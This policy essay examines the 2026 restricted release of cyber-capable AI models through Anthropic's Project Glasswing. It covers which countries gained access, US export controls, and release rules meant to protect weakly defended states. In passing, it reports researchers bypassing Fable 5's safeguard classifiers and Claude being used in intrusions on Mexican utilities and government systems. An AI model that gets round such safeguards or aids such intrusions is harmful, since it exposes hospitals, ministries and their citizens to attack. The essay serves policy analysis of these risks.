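In 2026 some AI models became so good at finding software flaws that their developers gave them to selected organisations first. These organisations could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic had to make the most important choices, and its published safety rules gave it little guidance on which countries to help.

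### Country resilience in the safety frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets thresholds for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, carry out sabotage, or do the work of whole research teams. The thresholds depend on what a model can do and how heavily people rely on it, not on how well the countries it reaches could withstand an attack.

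The nearest wording is Anthropic's remark that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", which is about AI companies rather than countries. Anthropic means that one careful developer cannot keep the world safe if its competitors are careless.

The policy also covers only very large disasters. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19. An attack that closed every hospital in Vanuatu for a month would be a national catastrophe but fall far below this level. Anthropic says it deals with other risks elsewhere, for example in its usage policy. The policy has no threshold for hacking, although hacking was the reason for the restricted launch in April.

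In the policy, Anthropic promises to develop recommendations for early detection and response, and to share them with policymakers, if a model could replace the few experts able to design new weapons of this kind. This could help countries prepare, but the policy does not specify whether Anthropic would share the recommendations with policymakers in Chad or Haiti.

OpenAI also restricts access based on what a model can do. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cyber capabilities. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's impact on the EU market, so a developer who follows it has to think about Europe first. The framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI comes closest to counting resilience,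 because it includes a test of what a society can absorb.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Even non-experts could use it to do this, according to the IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026). Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Most of the later dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

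| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who had access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview | About 50 partners, mostly American companies |
| 2 June | Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, once they met its security requirements |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model | The public (Fable 5, with strong safeguards) and a small number of Glasswing partners (Mythos 5, with fewer) |
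| 12 June | The US government barred all foreign nationals from both new models | Nobody, because Anthropic could not check users' nationality |
| 26 June | The US government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations | Bove counts over 100 companies and federal agencies |
| 30 June | The US government lifted the controls | The public again from 1 July (Fable 5); Glasswing partners abroad were still waiting for Mythos 5 |

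The first partners had nine weeks with Mythos Preview before Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. The organisations that joined in June had a week at most. These figures understate their protection, because Fable 5's safeguards are meant to stop attackers from using its hacking ability.

The most important safeguard is a set of *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check conversations for signs of hacking. They block suspicious requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set them to block many probably harmless requests, so that someone who gets slightly past the limit still cannot reach the dangerous capabilities. The limit applies to attackers everywhere, so it protects a ministry in Malawi as well as a bank in New York. But it also stops the ministry's own technician from using Fable 5's full ability to look for flaws in the ministry's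 software, while a Glasswing partner can use Mythos 5 for such work.

The US government imposed the controls after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the one working exploit the researchers had obtained. If so, this bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Still, the government lifted the controls after 18 days, by which time Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

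### The countries with access

Anthropic has not named most of its partners. NDTV lists Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among the first. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model by mid-April, and Computer Weekly reports that British banks got access at the end of the month.

NDTV, citing an unnamed source, lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea in the June group. A Financial Times report cited by 9to5Mac (2026) adds Samsung and NATO. None of the seven countries is a low-capacity state, and only India is not rich. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* says that only a small number of Indian organisations took part. At least nine countries in the group remain unnamed, and they could include a weaker state. Even if the group covered 20 countries, about nine-tenths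 of the world's states would have had no organisation in it.

European institutions had trouble getting access too. According to TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model*, the Wall Street Journal reported that the US administration had cited security in opposing a plan to add about 70 organisations. Anthropic reportedly told the European Commission to ask Washington for permission. By early June the EU said Anthropic had offered it access, and the company had invited ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to join Glasswing.

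ENISA lost its place after the export order. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, kept access to Mythos Preview in the meantime, and concludes that access followed the export rule rather than merit. The Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation* reports that South Korea's science ministry was still trying to establish the facts two days after the order.

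South Korea and the EU are rich allies of the United States with officials who can call Anthropic or the White House. A low-capacity state would have less influence if it lost access in the same way. Such a state would be unwise to depend on a restricted American model for its defence unless it had other protection.

### The 100-million test

Anthropic chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of these partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That figure was not a strict requirement for selection, and Anthropic did not explain how it counted the people affected.

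A test like this makes sense if a developer can supervise only a few partners and wants to protect as many people as possible. Suppose one partner maintains software with 500 million users, 2 per cent of whom live in low-capacity states. Repairing that software could protect 10 million people there, about thirty times the population of Vanuatu. Even a developer that cared only about weak states might therefore start with operating systems, browsers and other common software. Anthropic says most of the organisations in the June group provide critical infrastructure to many countries besides their own.

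But the test measures absolute harm, so it can exclude systems that only one small state uses. Only about 16 countries have more than 100 million people. In any other country, such as Costa Rica with about 5 million, a national tax system or civil registry could fail completely without affecting 100 million residents.

Small states usually run common software too, so they benefit when someone repairs it. Glasswing does less for the local parts of their systems, such as a payroll program a contractor wrote years ago or a password nobody has changed. In the intrusion at Monterrey's water utility, Claude tried to reach the control systems by guessing passwords, and software updates don't fix weak passwords.

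The IMF considers closed, industry-specific financial software harder to attack than open-source infrastructure. A small state's own programs might get some protection because they are also unusual. But the IMF expects such advantages to erode quickly as capable models spread.

Some software is common mainly in poorer countries. More than 100 countries and territories use ASYCUDA, a customs system from the United Nations trade agency UNCTAD. Many health ministries in Africa and Asia collect their data with DHIS2, an open-source system that the University of Oslo develops. An attack on either system could plausibly affect more than 100 million people, and a single team could repair each one for dozens of weak states at once. Anthropic has named so few partners that outsiders cannot tell whether either team has access.

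### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

By early June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic said the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and repairing them. The software's maintainer has to write and publish a fix, and then every organisation that uses the software has to install it. A powerful model can greatly speed up the maintainer's work, but installation depends on the people and equipment in each organisation.

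The evidence on how quickly low-capacity states install fixes is mostly indirect. WannaCry spread through English hospitals about two months after Microsoft published the relevant update, and most Australian government bodies fell short of the required security practices in 2024. If organisations in rich countries are this slow, ministries with fewer technicians are unlikely to be much faster, though some may have fewer systems to update. How much slower they are is unknown.

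Delays in installing fixes matter more as models find more flaws, as an invented example shows. Suppose attackers start to exploit a flaw two days after its fix comes out. A bank that installs fixes within three days is exposed for one day each time, while a ministry that takes 30 days is exposed for 28. With ten such fixes a year, spread evenly, the bank is exposed for 10 days and the ministry for 280. If AI raises the number of fixes to 30 a year, the bank is exposed for 30 days and the ministry all year.

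Finding flaws does not necessarily make the ministry worse off in the long run, because other models would probably discover many of the same flaws, and attackers could then use them before anyone had a fix. The example also does not apply to phones and browsers that update themselves. The danger is greatest for servers and other equipment that somebody has to update by hand, and for old or unlicensed software that no longer gets updates.

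Organisations outside Glasswing can use Claude Security, a product that scans code with Anthropic's public models and suggests repairs. It will help a ministry that writes its own software more than one that bought its systems from a supplier and has never seen the code. Anthropic says it wants to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to getting repaired software into use. Weak states would probably benefit more from help installing repairs than from the discovery of many more flaws.

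### Reasons for a narrow start

On 2 June Anthropic said that a wider release needed safeguards that it had not yet built and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later it released Fable 5 with safeguards it now considered strong enough. The quick change is a reason for some caution about both judgements, though the company had doubled its safeguards staff in the month before the launch.

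The other reason for starting with a few partners was limited time. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. Starting with partners whose software is used worldwide was a way to make the most of that period. Each additional partner would also have given attackers another place to steal access.

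Anthropic required partners to meet security standards because of that concern. But the requirement works against weak states, since an agency with poor defences needs more help and is less likely to meet the standards. Anthropic does not consider the present group sufficient. It estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the best tools. The roughly 200 partners in June were at most 0.1 per cent of that number.

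Some organisations outside the programme supported limiting access at first. In April, Graham Lee, the head of the South African bank Capitec, told TechCentral that attackers and defenders had usually got new tools at about the same time, and that it was "a very good thing" that Anthropic had given defenders a head start. Capitec had by then applied for access and was in talks with Anthropic. Standard Bank, also South African, agreed that developers should release such models widely only once they understood the risks.

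These views are not typical of a weak state. Standard Bank has more than 350 security staff and hires international security firms, many of which were already testing the most advanced AI tools, so it could benefit from a restricted model without being a partner. A finance ministry with two technicians and no such contracts would have to wait for its software suppliers.

### The criticism from the Global South

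In Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma*, the Indonesian commentator Tuhu Nugraha argues that restricted release leaves poorer countries with less warning, less time to prepare, and little say over what counts as harm or how much risk is acceptable. The people who test a model may then assume that every country has regulators and public institutions like their own.

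The first complaint fits the 2026 record well for most low-capacity states, but less well for the Global South as a whole. India joined the programme in June, while ENISA, which serves some of the world's richest countries, did not get in. Some American banks complained in April that JPMorgan had an unfair advantage. Access depended on the importance of an organisation's software and its relations with Anthropic and Washington, as well as on national wealth.

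The second complaint is harder to answer, because even if all the fixes reached Malawi on time, nobody in Malawi would have helped decide when a model was safe enough to release. Nugraha suggests that countries in the South pool their information about threats, run joint exercises and negotiate together for early warning and limited testing partnerships. The article is an opinion piece and gives no evidence of damage from late access. It was probably too early to expect any, since the restricted launch was in April and the first fixes were only beginning to spread.

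The IMF shares part of this concern, saying that emerging and developing economies "may be disproportionately exposed" because they often have fewer resources and attackers may choose regions with weaker defences. This is an informed judgement about how attackers behave, and the IMF offers no measurement of it. It also warns that temporarily withholding a model is unlikely to replace lasting defences.

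A full pause treats countries more equally than a restricted launch in one respect. It gives everyone time, whereas a restricted launch gives selected defenders both time and a powerful tool. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could catch up.

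### Middle powers and their options

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) considers the options for *middle powers*, meaning countries with some international influence but no frontier AI of their own. The British think tank published its analysis on 3 June and described the world beyond the first partners, the UK and the EU as "excluded". That description was already partly out of date, because Anthropic had announced its expansion to more than 15 countries the day before, but the options are still relevant.

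A middle power could align with the United States or China. It might offer an AI company public data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access to the latest models. Chatham House sees some merit in this, since the next big advance in hacking ability will probably come from one of those two countries. But it warns that an ally has no guarantee of access in a crisis. Nine days later, the export order cut off South Korea and the EU, which confirmed the warning.

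Chatham House prefers that countries coordinate through an existing network for sharing information about AI risks, which includes the EU, the UK, Japan and Kenya. Its members could add teams that respond quickly to attacks across borders. Negotiating as a group would give them more influence over AI companies, which want customers to trust them and would not benefit from a global breakdown. Switzerland, Singapore or the UK could host confidential talks if a crisis made official ones difficult.

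Low-capacity states would find both alignment and coordination harder. Many have little to offer an AI company beyond a small market, and alignment could bring the dependence that critics of bought protection fear. They may also lack the officials to take part in a technical network. Coordination still seems the better choice for them because they can benefit from a neighbour's work. If Kenya's specialists learned of a serious threat to mobile payments, they could warn Malawi or South Sudan within hours and at very little expense.

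### Early warnings

A government can benefit from a warning without having access to the model. The US government receives the most warning. After the dispute in June, Anthropic promised selected US agencies early access to its most capable new models, prompt notice when someone finds a serious way around its safeguards, and copies of its misuse reports before publication. Other governments may learn of the same problems from the published reports.

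In May, Anthropic was also preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board, a body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators from major economies, about weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system. TechCentral's *Anthropic to brief financial regulators on Mythos AI risk* (2026) notes that South Africa is a member. Most African countries are not, though the board consults non-members through regional groups. These groups could pass a warning to a small central bank, but it would help only if someone there had the time and knowledge to act on it.

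### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December

The most serious warning of the year came on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of models they had not yet released had led each of them to mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that keep internet traffic secure. Organisations cannot patch a weakness of this kind, so they have to replace the affected methods. The companies recommended the US government's standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, methods designed to resist future quantum computers. These methods use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

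Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first about their discoveries and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. On 2 December the government urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography faster, and eight companies supported the call that day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the source of the discoveries, in a statement that mentions no government other than that of the United States.

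They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, saying only that they had made them "in recent months". Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much longer the US government had to prepare than everyone else. Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how Mythos Preview had helped to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and to attack a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither result affected systems in use.

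Keeping the methods of breaking the affected cryptography secret probably helps weak states, because they are likely to be among the last to replace it and would be exposed for longest if criminals learned the methods. Keeping the names of the affected algorithms secret harms them more than it harms a large company, which can replace everything within a few months. A government with five specialists needs to know what to replace first.

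Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own changeover from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. This is evidently a big job even for companies with so many engineers. A government has to find every place where it uses the old methods, including websites, payment systems, links between ministries and the chips in identity cards. It must then ask each supplier whether its equipment supports the new methods, and replace whatever doesn't. Old and new systems also have to keep working together during the changeover.

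Part of the work will happen automatically, because the eight companies include Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, which can change the cryptography in their phones, browsers and online services through ordinary updates. A small ministry that keeps its email and files with one of these companies may have little to do for those services. The companies also said they were working to support governments, but did not name any or describe the help.

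A state's own systems will be harder to fix. In 2017 researchers found a cryptographic flaw in the chips of about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. Estonia suspended the cards' digital certificates and let holders renew them online or at an office. Though small, Estonia had experienced engineers and a system for updating cards remotely. A government that bought its identity cards from a foreign supplier and no longer has a maintenance contract might have to pay for new cards and deliver them to remote villages.

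## Decision rules and safeguards for the least protected countries

Anthropic chose most of its Glasswing partners by how many people an attack on their software could affect. A developer that wanted to give weak states more weight would need a different rule for cases where a release helps well-protected countries and harms badly protected ones. It would also need ways to reduce the harm, since it usually has options other than releasing a model or withholding it.

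### Three rules

Under a *total-benefit rule*, the developer adds up the expected gains and losses in every country and releases the model if the sum is positive. The ethical case for this rule is that it is impartial, so a death in Haiti counts as much as a death in Canada. Supporters can add that everyone gains in the long run, because a country that loses from one release will probably gain from the next. This holds only if losses fall more or less at random, and not on the same badly protected countries each time. Economists often reply that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but the rule doesn't require compensation.

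Under a *weighted rule*, the developer multiplies gains and losses in the worst-protected countries by a number greater than 1 before adding them up. One reason is that the same loss hurts poor people more. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, a common assumption in economics, an extra dollar is worth 30 times as much to someone on $2,000 a year as to someone on $60,000. Another reason is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the priority view, that helping people matters more the worse off they are, even when the help improves their lives by the same amount.

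The main difficulty is choosing the weight. A weight of 30 would outweigh almost everything else, and it reflects poverty rather than poor protection, which do not always go together. The weight can't come from the disaster studies either. If people in the least developed regions are eight times as likely to die in a storm, the expected losses already include that difference, and multiplying by eight would count it twice. The weight should also apply to people rather than states. Otherwise the 320,000 people of Vanuatu would count for as much as the 170 million or so in Bangladesh.

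Under a *no-worse-off rule*, the developer refuses any release that would leave the worst-protected countries worse off than they would be without it, however much others gain. The ethical case depends on consent, which people in those countries did not give. They also receive little of the profit and often have no court in which to sue. Medical researchers may not knowingly sacrifice a few patients to help many others, and a developer arguably has no more right to do so. The International Court of Justice applied a related principle to states in 1949, when it held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of other states.

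This rule can block releases that do far more good than harm, including in other poor countries. If a model would save 100,000 lives in India and Nigeria but slightly increase bank fraud in Haiti, the developer would have to withhold it. With nearly 200 countries, almost any useful technology probably leaves one of them a little worse off. The rule is workable only if it ignores very small losses, or if somebody can make up for the loss with money or better defences.

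### A worked example

The figures here are invented, and the units could be millions of dollars. A developer is about to release a model that would be useful in two states but would also lead to new attacks on both. State A, which is strong, would gain 100 from using the model and face 100 attempted attacks. Five per cent of the attacks would succeed and cost 10 each, so State A would lose 50, for a net gain of 50.

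State B, which is weak, would gain only 10 and face 20 attempted attacks. Of these, 25 per cent would succeed, each causing a loss of 8, so B would lose 40 in total and end up 30 worse off. Both states would suffer five successful attacks, and A would lose more in absolute terms, but only A would gain enough to cover its losses.

| Option (invented figures) | State A | State B | Unweighted total |
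|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +50 | −30 | +20 |
| Delay; B's attack success rate falls to 10% | +40 | −7 | +33 |
| Delay cut short; B's rate falls only to 20% | +40 | −23 | +17 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the only choice is between releasing now and never, a developer using the total-benefit rule releases the model, because the total is +20. Under the weighted rule, the developer refuses once B's weight exceeds 1.67, because B's loss of 30 then counts for more than A's gain of 50. Under the no-worse-off rule, the developer refuses.

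A delay can make much of this disagreement unnecessary. Suppose waiting reduces A's benefits by 10 and B's by 1, and B uses the time to install updates and set up backups. The success rate of attacks on B falls from 25 to 10 per cent, so B's losses fall from 40 to 16. B's net outcome is then −7 and A's is +40. The total of +33 is higher than for immediate release, so even a developer that gives B no extra weight should wait.

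B would still lose 7, so the no-worse-off rule would still forbid the release. A could solve this by paying B at least 7 out of its gain of 40. Otherwise, B's attack success rate would have to fall to about 5.6 per cent, which few delays would achieve because the weak state would need to be almost as well defended as the strong one.

Suppose a rival publishes a similar open-weight model partway through the delay. B has less time to prepare, and its attack success rate falls only to 20 per cent. B ends up at −23 and the total is +17, slightly worse than for immediate release. The delay raised B's result by 7 but lowered A's by 10, so it was justified only if B's weight is above about 1.43. A developer can't know in advance whether a rival will release first. With these figures, a developer that gives B no extra weight should wait if the chance of that is below about 81 per cent.

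If attackers can do just as much with the rival's model, B will suffer the attacks whether or not the first developer releases its own, and withholding that developer's model only deprives B of some benefits. The marginal risk is then close to zero, and even the no-worse-off rule may permit the release. But if every developer reasons this way, the small increases in risk still add up for B.

The result also depends on B's benefit, which is as hard to estimate as its losses. If the model were worth 50 to B instead of 10, B would gain 10 overall from immediate release, and all three rules would allow it.

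### Safeguards and open weights

The practical options reduce different parts of expected harm, and some stop working once a model's weights are public.

| Option | Main effect | With open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for defenders | Fewer attacks succeed | Works only before publication, though the repairs last |
| Country-specific safeguards | Fewer attempts | Does not work, because users can remove them |
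| Delay tied to patch uptake | Fewer attacks succeed | Works only before publication |
| Funded capacity-building | Fewer attacks succeed, and each does less damage | Works |
| Developer liability | More careful releases; compensation for victims | Works in part |

A developer could give national response teams early access to a model before releasing it to the public. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls this differential access and sets out three levels: promoting access for everyone or for particular defenders, managing it through vetting, and denying it by default to all but a few. Organisations usually need more skill to qualify for more powerful models. This is sensible for security, but it means the weakest states get access last.

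The proposal partly addresses the needs of organisations that are important but poorly equipped, such as power companies with decades-old control systems. The developer can give access to the specialist firms that protect them. For the most dangerous models, the operator can give no one else access and test other organisations' systems itself. In a low-capacity state, a regional response team could arrange such tests for several ministries and give each a short list of repairs ranked by urgency. The governments would have to let outsiders probe their networks, and some would refuse.

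Such tests could find problems that updates to common software do not fix. *Asymmetry by Design* lists five attacks or campaigns against critical infrastructure. They are not a representative sample, but in all five the main problem was a badly configured system rather than a flaw in the software. In 2021, for example, attackers entered the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline through a remote login that did not require a second verification step. A ministry with two technicians could correct this kind of mistake in a day.

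Developers should keep early access on their own servers, even if they plan to publish the weights later. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company made it available to researchers on request.

*Country-specific safeguards.* Stricter refusals for users in a weak state do little against attackers abroad, and sorting countries into groups has its own problems. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that gave trusted allies easy access to advanced chips and models, denied it to adversaries and set quotas for most other countries. Within four months it announced that it would withdraw the rule. Gupta and Reddie (2026) object in *The LLM Mirage* that the rule's tiers followed alliances and supply chains rather than evidence of misuse. A company that grouped countries by resilience could end up doing the same.

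Tying the safeguard to the target would probably be better. A developer could block attacks on the networks of hospitals and government bodies that had registered with it, unless the user proved they had permission to test them. In the Mexican intrusions, Claude ran commands directly on government systems, so there was activity to detect. Skilled attackers would try to disguise their targets, but unskilled attackers are often a small ministry's main worry. This safeguard would not protect against someone running an open-weight model on their own computer.

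*Delay tied to patch uptake.* A developer usually sets a delay in weeks or months. It could instead wait until enough organisations had installed the patches that its model made necessary. For example, it might release the model once 80 per cent of the affected government servers in the slowest third of countries were up to date, or after four months if that came first. The time limit is essential because some servers will never be updated and could otherwise hold up the release indefinitely.

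Outsiders can measure part of this by scanning the internet for servers that run old versions of software. They can't see machines inside a ministry's network, and the scans reveal little about passwords or backups. A developer would therefore have some idea of whether a country had prepared, but could easily overestimate its preparations.

Waiting is feasible, and it matters most for open-weight models because the developer cannot recall them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recounts that OpenAI said it would test a planned open-weight model, its first since GPT-2 in 2019, against its own safety framework, and later postponed the release, citing safety concerns. The framework covers the model's capabilities, so this is a precedent for delaying a release but not for considering how ready other countries are for it.

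*Funded capacity-building.* Better-trained staff, tested backups and newer equipment help protect a country whichever AI model an attacker uses. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes paying for AI development in poorer countries through funds at the United Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks. The proposal is based partly on the Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects in developing countries. The funds would mainly support research, infrastructure and public data, so some of the money would need to be set aside for defence against attacks.

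Some of the money would have to cover running costs. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, warns that the most powerful AI needs increasing amounts of computing power per use. With the same budget, an attacker can concentrate on one promising part of a network, while a defender has to check all of it. A free account may therefore be of little use to a ministry that cannot afford to run the model for long.

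Donors would also need to check what they had paid for. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found evidence of implementation for only 45 per cent of active AI governance frameworks in the Global South. It also found that 78 per cent of the frameworks there are not legally binding, compared with 42 per cent in the Global North. These figures cover AI policy in general, not cybersecurity, but they suggest that a strategy document is easier to fund than a change in practice. A fund could check for a change in practice by having an inspector watch a ministry restore its payroll from a backup.

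In the worked example, the two states lose 11 in benefits because of the delay. If money could lower B's attack success rate to 10 per cent before an immediate release, spending it would be better than delaying as long as the amount was below 11. In practice, B would need both money and a delay, because new staff and equipment take time to arrive and a ministry without money may be unable to use the time.

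*Developer liability.* A company that has to pay for harm abroad has a financial reason to consider weak states before it releases a model. Withers recommends that the United States clarify what counts as reasonable care by AI developers and who is liable for cyber harms. But a hospital in Malawi hit by a cyberattack would still have to find out which model the attacker used and then sue a foreign company. When criminals run an open-weight model on their own machines, there may be no record of which model they used.

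Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that liability influences companies but has little effect on people who misuse a model for non-commercial reasons. It is also unclear how far the original developer is responsible once someone else has altered its model. Still, a company that publishes weights can lose a lawsuit years later, so liability can affect its decision to publish if it has money and operates in a country whose courts enforce the judgment.

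A compensation fund would avoid much of the litigation. Tran describes how COVAX, which supplied COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries, set up schemes with the WHO and UNICEF to compensate people injured by the vaccines. Claimants did not have to prove fault, and the schemes covered conflict zones and states with weak courts. A fund for AI harm would be harder to run because it is often impossible to tell whether an attacker used AI, so the fund might have to cover all severe cyberattacks.

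Deciding who should pay is harder. Under the American nuclear liability law of 1957, reactor operators were liable whether or not they were at fault. Private insurance covered the first $50–65 million, and the federal government guaranteed the rest. Tran warns that a similar guarantee for AI could let companies keep the profits while the public bears the losses. Developers could reduce this problem by paying a levy into the fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue. But an open-weight developer with little revenue would then pay little, however much harm its model did.

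### The costs of holding models back

Withholding a model also does harm, some of it to the countries the delay is meant to protect. A nurse with no specialist to call loses a source of advice, and a ministry's technician loses a tool for finding flaws in the ministry's systems. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give the example of programs that find software flaws automatically, which have outperformed humans for years and which anyone can download. These programs became standard tools for defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do.

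Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes a similar case for open weights. Only 39 countries host data centres for the major public cloud services, and only 30 of those countries offer the chips that advanced AI needs. Most governments can't train a large model, but many could adapt a small open one and run it on ordinary servers, without sending citizens' data abroad. Gomes argues that if developers take that option away, people will turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and unsupervised foreign providers.

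The evidence for this last point is mixed. Gomes cites an American case involving at least $160 million worth of smuggled chips. In a 2025 survey of cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that staff in their organisations were using banned AI tools. These findings show that people get around restrictions, but not that restrictions increase total harm. Most of the evidence also concerns chips and office software rather than the temporary withholding of a dangerous model.

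How much a weak state loses from a delay depends on how much it could have done with the model. The head of the United Nations University observes in a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) that an openly licensed system can remain out of reach because the data, computers and expertise to run it are elsewhere. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. A three-month delay would therefore probably do the weakest states little harm, as the example assumes. The harm would grow if developers kept models from them for years, and even a three-month delay could do a lot of harm in fields where a country has only a handful of experts.

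Another objection is that outsiders would be deciding for the people affected, since a developer can give a poor country a weight of 2 without asking anyone there what they want. Gupta and Reddie write that safety through scarcity amounts to enforced technological underdevelopment for countries in the Global South. A poor country might reasonably accept more online fraud in return for better schools and faster growth, just as rich countries accepted the dangers of cars.

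This is a serious objection to long restrictions, but it also applies to early release. A company in San Francisco that publishes a model early also decides for people in Mali, who can't undo the decision. The objection is therefore mainly a reason to consult them. It is not obvious whom to consult, because a military government may want a hacking model to use against its opponents, even if it tells the developer that the model is for defence.

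How much time a restriction can gain also matters. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. The policy researcher Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that falling costs keep closing the gap. Something that first takes a world-class computing cluster may run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later. Governments would have to watch more and more people to keep a particular hacking ability from spreading, and their efforts would become less effective over time.

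Toner still favours short delays. She calls the interval before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what is coming and can prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan mainly oppose governments taking emergency powers over what companies may release. They accept that testing before release could give defenders more time. A company that chooses to wait three months, and explains why, avoids most of their objections.

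In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue that it must become central. This fits the evidence on open-weight models well. If attackers will have the capability within a year anyway, protection that works against any model is worth more than a longer delay.

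But resilience is hardest to build in the states that need it most. Kapoor and Narayanan write that it requires a government to pass laws, find money, coordinate its agencies and warn organisations of new threats. They doubt that the US federal government is good at this, and if it struggles, Haiti's government can't be expected to manage alone. Anyone who argues for relying on resilience in weak states therefore needs to say who will pay for it and who will do the work.

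The short lead time also limits what a delay can achieve. Four months is too short to train a national cybersecurity workforce, but a small government could install a particular update, require a second step at login and store a copy of its tax records offline. A delay seems worthwhile when the developer can name tasks like these, has told the people who must do them and has found somebody to help. Otherwise, many weak states would probably be no better prepared when the delay ends.

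### Proposals from the affected countries

In their own proposals, researchers and officials from developing countries tend to ask for access and influence rather than longer delays. In the foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls for "responsible openness" of models and fair access to computing power and data. He also links safety to the readiness of institutions, which is close to the argument about state capacity.

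Gomes considers two ways to give poorer countries access while keeping some oversight. One is to restrict the models themselves but offer subsidised, monitored cloud access, so that somebody can still detect misuse. This would suit the weak state in the worked example, which would keep most of the benefit without giving attackers an uncontrolled copy. But the country would still depend on a foreign company that could cut off the service.

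Gomes prefers instead to leave model weights open and use chips that can verify and record what people run on them, with oversight from an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. These hardware safeguards could keep working after a developer had published a model. But, as Gomes acknowledges, a great many existing chips lack them, and a government could misuse the records to watch its citizens. The proposal is unlikely to help with releases in the next year or two.

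Stinckwich and colleagues, writing for the United Nations University with support from the Asian Development Bank, recommend that countries build the ability to evaluate and audit AI systems locally before they adopt them. They also want a clear record of who is responsible for each part of a system, and a way for people to seek redress. A local team could test whether a model refuses dangerous requests in Hausa or Haitian Creole, a check that a laboratory in California might overlook. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) says that some AI risks fall disproportionately on less developed countries. The government safety institutes it lists are all in rich economies: the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada.

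Poorer countries may have more influence over the rules on AI than they seem to. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) compares AI with earlier negotiations on climate change and patents. In the patent negotiations, developing countries argued that public health mattered more than patent rights, and this affected how the international rules on medicines worked. The paper also considers what would happen if these countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development. They might then oppose restrictions that others had designed to protect them.

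Abungu and colleagues focus mainly on AI that escapes human control, and their examples of influential countries include India, Singapore and Brazil. All three have far more capable governments than Haiti or South Sudan. A developer that consulted only the most prominent countries in the Global South could hear nothing from the least protected ones. Regional bodies such as the African Union and the Caribbean Community could nominate people from smaller states, and a developer could pay for their time and brief them in confidence before a major release.
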